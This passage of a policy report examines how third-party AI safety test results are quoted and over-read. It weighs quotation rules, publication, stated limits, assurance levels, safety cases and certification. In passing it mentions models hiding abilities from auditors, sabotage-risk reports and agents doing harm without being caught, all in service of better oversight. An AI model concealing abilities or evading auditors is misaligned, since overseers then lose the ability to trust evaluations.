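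The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had rules since the 1970s against presenting a medical device as officially approved when it has only passed a lesser step. A company can often sell a new device after showing the FDA that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, which is usually much easier than getting the agency's approval. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification* (2012), any claim that "creates an impression of official approval" because of this step is misbranding, and US law forbids the sale of misbranded devices. A companion rule, *Misbranding by reference to establishment registration or to registration number*, covers companies that have merely registered with the agency.

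The rules cover any impression of approval, not just the word "approved", so a company can't get round them by using an FDA logo instead. The FDA sends warning letters to companies that break the rules, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Avoiding Misbranding* (2022). So the agency does enforce the rules, but companies were still breaking them after four decades. The letters don't show whether patients can tell a cleared device from an approved one, and many probably can't.

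A similar rule could bar developers from implying that a model has official approval because CAISI tested it. But the FDA can enforce its rules through its power over what companies sell, and CAISI has no such power.

The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, gives new cars up to five stars for crash safety and tells carmakers how to advertise the ratings. Under its *Government 5-Star Safety Ratings for Motor Vehicles Advertising and Communication Usage Guidelines*, an advertisement may say that a car got the "highest" rating, but not that it is "perfect" or the "safest". It may compare two cars' overall scores only if they have the same body style and weigh within 250 pounds of each other. Advertisers must not use a rating before NHTSA has posted it, or quote any federal employee. Either of the last two rules, applied to AI, would have prohibited Anthropic's sentence about what CAISI's researchers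 thought of its safeguards.

A dispute over these guidelines began in October 2018, when Tesla wrote in a blog post that its Model 3 had the lowest probability of injury of any vehicle NHTSA had ever tested. Ten days later the agency's chief counsel sent Elon Musk a cease-and-desist letter. Tesla's lawyer replied that the company had given consumers "fair and objective information". The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that the agency also planned to ask the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. Tesla and NHTSA had also clashed in 2013, when Tesla claimed the equivalent of 5.4 stars for its Model S on a five-star scale.

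KSL NewsRadio's *Tesla calls Model 3 the safest car ever tested* (2019) reported the following August that Tesla was making the claim despite the letter. NHTSA's guidelines also let the agency place a "Buyer Alert" beside a car's ratings, remove the ratings in serious cases, or refer a knowing violation to the Justice Department. Removing ratings over a bad advertisement is an awkward punishment, though, because car buyers lose accurate information.

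In AI, the industry consortium MLCommons has written unusually detailed rules for its benchmarks, including MLPerf, which measures how fast computers train and run AI models. The *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require a company to print "unverified" next to any score it has not submitted for review. Anyone can report a violation, and the offender then has three business days to take the material down. MLCommons can also name the offender publicly, permanently mark its results as non-compliant or refuse its future results, so a chip maker that wants to enter the next round has good reason to obey.

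MLCommons also runs AILuminate, which grades the safety of chatbots using more than 24,000 prompts per language. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* require a company that quotes its grade to give the language, the benchmark and its version, the system tested and the date the company looked up the result. The company must not imply that MLCommons endorses the product. The guidelines include a model sentence for an imaginary chatbot graded "Very Good".

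That sentence meets every requirement but could still mislead a buyer. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that the grades are relative to a reference that combines the two best-scoring small open models. "Good" therefore means about as safe as those models, which may not be safe enough for a children's helpline. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* warns people not to rely solely on the benchmark, but a company that quotes its grade doesn't have to repeat the warning.

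The guidelines also forbid anyone to publish unofficial AILuminate results. This stops a developer from advertising a good score on a practice test, but it could also deter a researcher from publishing a bad one. MLCommons relies largely on its trademark to enforce this rule, which may not be enough against an outsider. In the vacuum-cleaner case, Consumers Union couldn't stop a company from quoting its review accurately.

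Singapore's AI Verify has a disclaimer, but its website appears to have no comparable public rules on quotation. IMDA, the government agency that developed AI Verify, says in *About artificial intelligence (AI)* that the framework does not guarantee that a system is safe or free of bias. Companies run the software on their own systems and can share the reports it generates. A company could still truthfully advertise that it had tested its product with the Singapore government's framework, and few customers would guess that the company had run the test itself. The risk has probably grown since May 2025, when the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* began to cover generative AI.

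METR and UK AISI do not appear to publish rules like these either. They could write such rules into their agreements with developers, for example by requiring any announcement to use the tester's own summary. But they have little to withhold from a developer that refuses. MLCommons can exclude a chip maker from a contest the company wants to enter, whereas METR needs the developer's permission to test a model before release.

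### Publishing the report and correcting misuse

Quotation rules do little to restrain journalists and consultants, who never signed them. SPEC, an older benchmark organisation, says its trademark policy also applies to the press, but a newspaper could probably ignore it. Publishing the whole report is a better approach because it lets these writers check what the developer said.

Most writers covering GPT-5.6 Sol kept METR's warning about its estimates but left out the terms of OpenAI's review, which suggests that stating a test's limits works for only some of them. Reporters covering Fable 5's new safeguards had no CAISI report to check.

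The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks testers to state the purpose of a test and the contexts its results apply to. Britain's AI Security Institute describes the paper as a case for maximum transparency, with exceptions for material such as biological-weapons questions and ways of getting past safeguards. These exceptions are reasonable because a published question set could help both criminals and developers who want a better score.

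*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that when a report must stay partly secret, the company should publish a summary with the auditor's signed statement that it is fair. This would take little effort and is probably a good idea. If OpenAI had needed METR's signature on its summary of the Sol report, METR could have asked it to mention OpenAI's right to approve the text. But an auditor who depends on the company for future work might sign a summary that is only barely fair.

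Giving testers the right to correct misquotations in public would help with exaggerations that appear later. Confidentiality agreements could always allow a tester to say "we did not find that", with enough detail to be believed. They would also have to protect the tester's access for a fixed period, such as the developer's next two models, because testers would otherwise rarely dare to use the right. Even a prompt correction reaches fewer people than the original claim, though NHTSA's Buyer Alert is better placed than most because it appears where people look up the rating.

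Testers could also publish a list of the tests that produced no public result. MLCommons does something similar for one set of AILuminate results, naming systems it left out because their developers had prohibited benchmarking or asked for the results to be omitted. These include versions of xAI's Grok-3 and Tencent's Hunyuan. Readers can't tell whether those systems did badly, but they know which ones are missing. METR's secrecy about unreleased models would make such a list harder to publish, at least until the models came out.

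### Results with their limits built in

A claim can be public and still be too vague to check. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards and 24 reports by the benchmark project HELM. Only 38% of the claims were well supported. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26% well supported and 28% unsubstantiated. The ratings depend on a three-point scale and some judgement, but the shortfall in support is large.

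The tester can fix much of this when writing the result. Suppose that an invented tester, Tarn Evaluations, examines an invented model, Osprey 2, made by a company called Larkfield. A vague statement of the result might read:

> Independent experts at Tarn Evaluations tested Osprey 2 before its launch and found no dangerous hacking abilities.

A better one would be:

> In a three-week test in October 2026, Tarn Evaluations found no sign that Osprey 2.1, working alone, could break into a small company's network. With its safeguards switched off, the model failed all five attempts on each of 60 simulated networks. It might still be able to break into up to about 5% of similar networks. We could read the model's reasoning but could not train it further. We did not test how much it helps human hackers, what it knows about biological weapons, or how well its safeguards work. Larkfield chose the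 dates and checked this text for confidential information, but did not pay us. We advise against relying on this result after 31 March 2027, or after Larkfield changes the model or gives it new tools. We have not approved Osprey 2 for any use.

The 5% comes from applying the rule of three to the 60 networks. Tarn made five attempts on each network, and counting all 300 as trials would lower the bound to 1%. But attempts on the same network are not independent, because a model that fails to get in once will probably fail again.

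Word order also affects whether a test's limits are quoted along with its result. Transformer ended its quotation from METR just before the words about the harness, which was easy because they came last. The better statement gives the date and length of the test before the finding, and the version and type of network in the same sentence. Brundage and colleagues also put the limits first in a sample conclusion that begins "Within our three-week evaluation using API access". A writer can still cut such words, but is less likely to do so by accident.

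Some organisations already report AI tests in roughly this way. UMass Chan Medical School's *Reports, Remediation, and Reassessment* ties each assessment to a system version, a configuration, a group of learners and an intended use. This takes almost no extra work, since the tester already knows the facts. There is little evidence that it changes what readers believe. In Sumner and colleagues' research, caveats in press releases often reappeared in the news, but nobody seems to have tested how software buyers respond to a statement like Tarn's.

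The obvious weakness is length. Larkfield's sales staff will not put eight sentences on a slide, so Tarn should decide in advance that the first sentence may be quoted alone but the second may not. The expiry date could also mislead. Some people, used to dates on passports and milk, will take "31 March 2027" as a promise that Osprey 2 is fine until then.

A date is also a crude guide to when a result no longer applies. Brundage and colleagues would prefer a "live" result that lapses as soon as one of its stated conditions, such as the model version, changes. They admit there is no agreement yet on how large a change should count. If every small update counted, results would lapse too soon to be useful.

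The Office for Digital Identities and Attributes' *UK CertifID Trust Mark* (2026) allows a digital identity company in Britain to display the government's mark only while its service is certified and on an official register. A similar public register of AI test results could let buyers check which are still current, though old slides citing outdated results would keep circulating.

### Levels of assurance

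A vendor can answer "yes" to the question "Has a third party tested this model?" on a buyer's form whether the test took three days or three years. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, has proposed a scale that would distinguish between such tests. He founded the nonprofit AVERI to press for outside audits of AI companies, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

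Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, auditors spend a few weeks or a little longer on one system and take much of what the company tells them on trust. AAL-2 takes months. The auditors repeat some of the company's own tests, read internal documents and interview staff, so they may notice if the company has reported only its best results. At AAL-3, they stay for years, with full access to the models and the authority to look into anything. AAL-4 is meant to catch deliberate deception, even by a company that has tampered with its own computers.

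The paper's most useful feature is probably its list of what each level can't detect. An AAL-1 audit can miss abilities that take skill to bring out, training runs the company didn't mention, and anything the company hides on purpose. METR's work on Sol looks like an AAL-1 audit in its access and length. If METR had labelled it that way, a buyer who knew the scale would have learned more from the label than from most of the news stories.

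Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all of the most advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 if serious investment began soon, and that AAL-4 was infeasible at the time.

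The scale's one serious risk is that many buyers will assume a higher number means a safer model. An AAL measures how thoroughly the auditors looked, not what they found, so an auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are terrible. Common Criteria, the certification scheme for IT products, has long had seven assurance levels that buyers can misread in the same way.

Graded marks can also confuse people about what was tested. UL Solutions' *AI Model Transparency Marketing Claim Verification* offers a mark, graded from Silver to Diamond, that depends mainly on how well a company describes its data, its system and its arrangements for user consent. A dangerous model could correctly receive a Diamond mark if the company described it honestly, but most customers would probably take the mark as praise for the model.

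There is little evidence for AALs so far beyond a few assessments at the lowest level. The paper's contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and some of these organisations could gain work if companies adopted the scheme. The contributors also know the most about such tests, so this isn't a reason to reject the scheme, but somebody else should check whether buyers understand the levels.

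### Safety cases

The remedies so far all leave the tester's result as the main thing a buyer sees. A safety case instead presents a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer makes the argument and has to defend it, and an outside test is one piece of the evidence.

Larkfield, for example, might claim that releasing Osprey 2 will not lead to more break-ins at small companies. It would first have to show either that the model can't help much or that its safeguards stop people from using that help. Tarn's test supports the first point only for a model working alone, and only if Tarn brought out the model's full ability. Larkfield would still need either a study of how much Osprey 2 helps human hackers or good evidence that the safeguards work, along with a way to notice misuse after the release.

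A buyer can skip the warning in Tarn's statement that "we did not test how much it helps human hackers." In a safety case, that missing test is a gap in Larkfield's argument that Larkfield has to fill. This puts the burden on the company that knows the model best and profits from it.

AI developers already write similar arguments. One appears in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which METR reviewed. METR now proposes that developers work with it to produce and share evidence on questions such as whether their internal AI agents could do serious harm without being caught. This seems a better use of METR's staff than building another set of software tasks that are too easy for the newest models.

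Other industries have used safety cases for decades, and the one for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod fleet failed. BAE Systems had finished it not long before September 2006, when a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had supported the sign-off without reading BAE's reports.

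The Nimrod's safety case had the weakness it was supposed to cure, because people trusted an independent name without checking the work behind it. An AI company could produce the same kind of document, hundreds of pages long, with METR's or UK AISI's results in an appendix, so someone outside the company has to read the whole argument and be free to reject it. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors verify most or all of a safety case at AAL-2, which partly explains the cost of that level.

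### Certifying AI models

UK AISI wrote in an early account of its work that the science was "too nascent" for independent tests to serve as certification. Demand for something like certification has still grown. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls third-party evaluators "crucial to supporting trusted adoption of advanced AI". It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testers that includes Britain's and America's. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents large developers, says outside assessments may help build confidence in safety claims. According to CEPA, a think tank, OpenAI's Sam Altman has called for a US-led forum to set standards, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supports an American standards body.

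The best argument for certification is that buyers already treat test results as approval. A real certificate would at least require somebody to write a standard, set a pass mark beforehand and answer for the verdict. Certification could also help careful developers. Brundage and colleagues point out that they now pay for safety work while less careful rivals can make similar claims cheaply. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness*, a US government review of ways to hold AI companies accountable, cites a similar argument that certification could make vendors compete on ethics.

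However, a certificate based on immature tests could mislead people more than an honest report does. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and the test catches 60% of the dangerous ones and passes the other 80. Suppose that buyers who receive an ordinary report also run their own small trials, which catch half of those 80. Then 40 dangerous models get through. If buyers skip their trials because they trust a certificate, all 80 get through. The certifier's test would have to catch 80% of the dangerous models, instead of 60%, to make up for the lost trials.

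This objection is weaker for buyers who run no trials. A company that treats testing as a formality has no trials to give up, and would be better off with a certificate that somebody could withdraw. But nobody knows how many buyers are like this, or what the tests' true detection rates are. Testers could begin to measure those rates by training models to have a known ability and hide it, then counting how often other testers find it. Until they do, a certifier would have trouble defending any pass mark.

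Developers can also train for a fixed standard. Brundage and colleagues worry about audits becoming a "checkbox exercise", and note that standards bodies often take years to revise a standard while AI can change within months. A vaguer standard would be easier to keep up to date, but developers could then look for the most lenient auditor.

Some of the resistance is to licensing, which is stricter than certification because a company can't sell its product without a licence. According to NTIA's review, the security firm Trail of Bits opposed a general licensing scheme for AI because definitions of AI are broad enough to include ordinary software. OpenAI supported licences, but only for the most capable future models. Trail of Bits' objection applies much less to a certificate for a dozen leading models.

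One proposal tries to improve the American government's own tests. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency helps set the classified standard for hacking ability and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that outside experts should be able to catch mistakes. It suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while government agencies keep the final decision, as in FedRAMP. These centres have an advantage over FedRAMP's assessors, whom companies pay, because they take no money from developers.

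The split would probably make the results more accurate, but agencies could still override them, just as FedRAMP overrode its reviewers' doubts about Microsoft's GCC High. The tests would also remain classified, so buyers would learn no more about a model than they do now.

A more modest approach would be to certify only what testers can already measure well, such as how a company protects a model from theft. Tests of such protection are much older than tests for dangerous abilities. The certificate's name would have to identify what was tested, to avoid the kind of confusion that Clavister's firewall certificate invited.

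### Costs and evidence compared

This table shows the evidence on whether each remedy keeps people from reading too much into a test. None of the six remedies has had a controlled trial with buyers of AI.

| Remedy | Cost | Who must act | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on quotation | Low, apart from enforcement | Testers and benchmark organisations, or regulators if the rules are to bind everyone | Moderate: long use for medical devices and cars, but companies still break the rules |
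| Full publication and a right to correct | Low | Testers, with developers' agreement | Moderate for publication, judging by coverage of Sol; very little for corrections |
| Limits built into the result | Very low | Testers | Limited: caveats in health press releases often reach the news |
| Assurance levels | About $300,000 for the cheapest audit, and several million dollars a year for the strictest | Auditors and developers | Weak: a proposal with a few early examples |
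| Safety cases | High, mostly in expert time | Developers, with outside reviewers | Mixed: long use in other industries, with serious failures |
| Certification | Highest | Governments, certifiers and developers | Long use for aircraft, but no comparable record for AI models |
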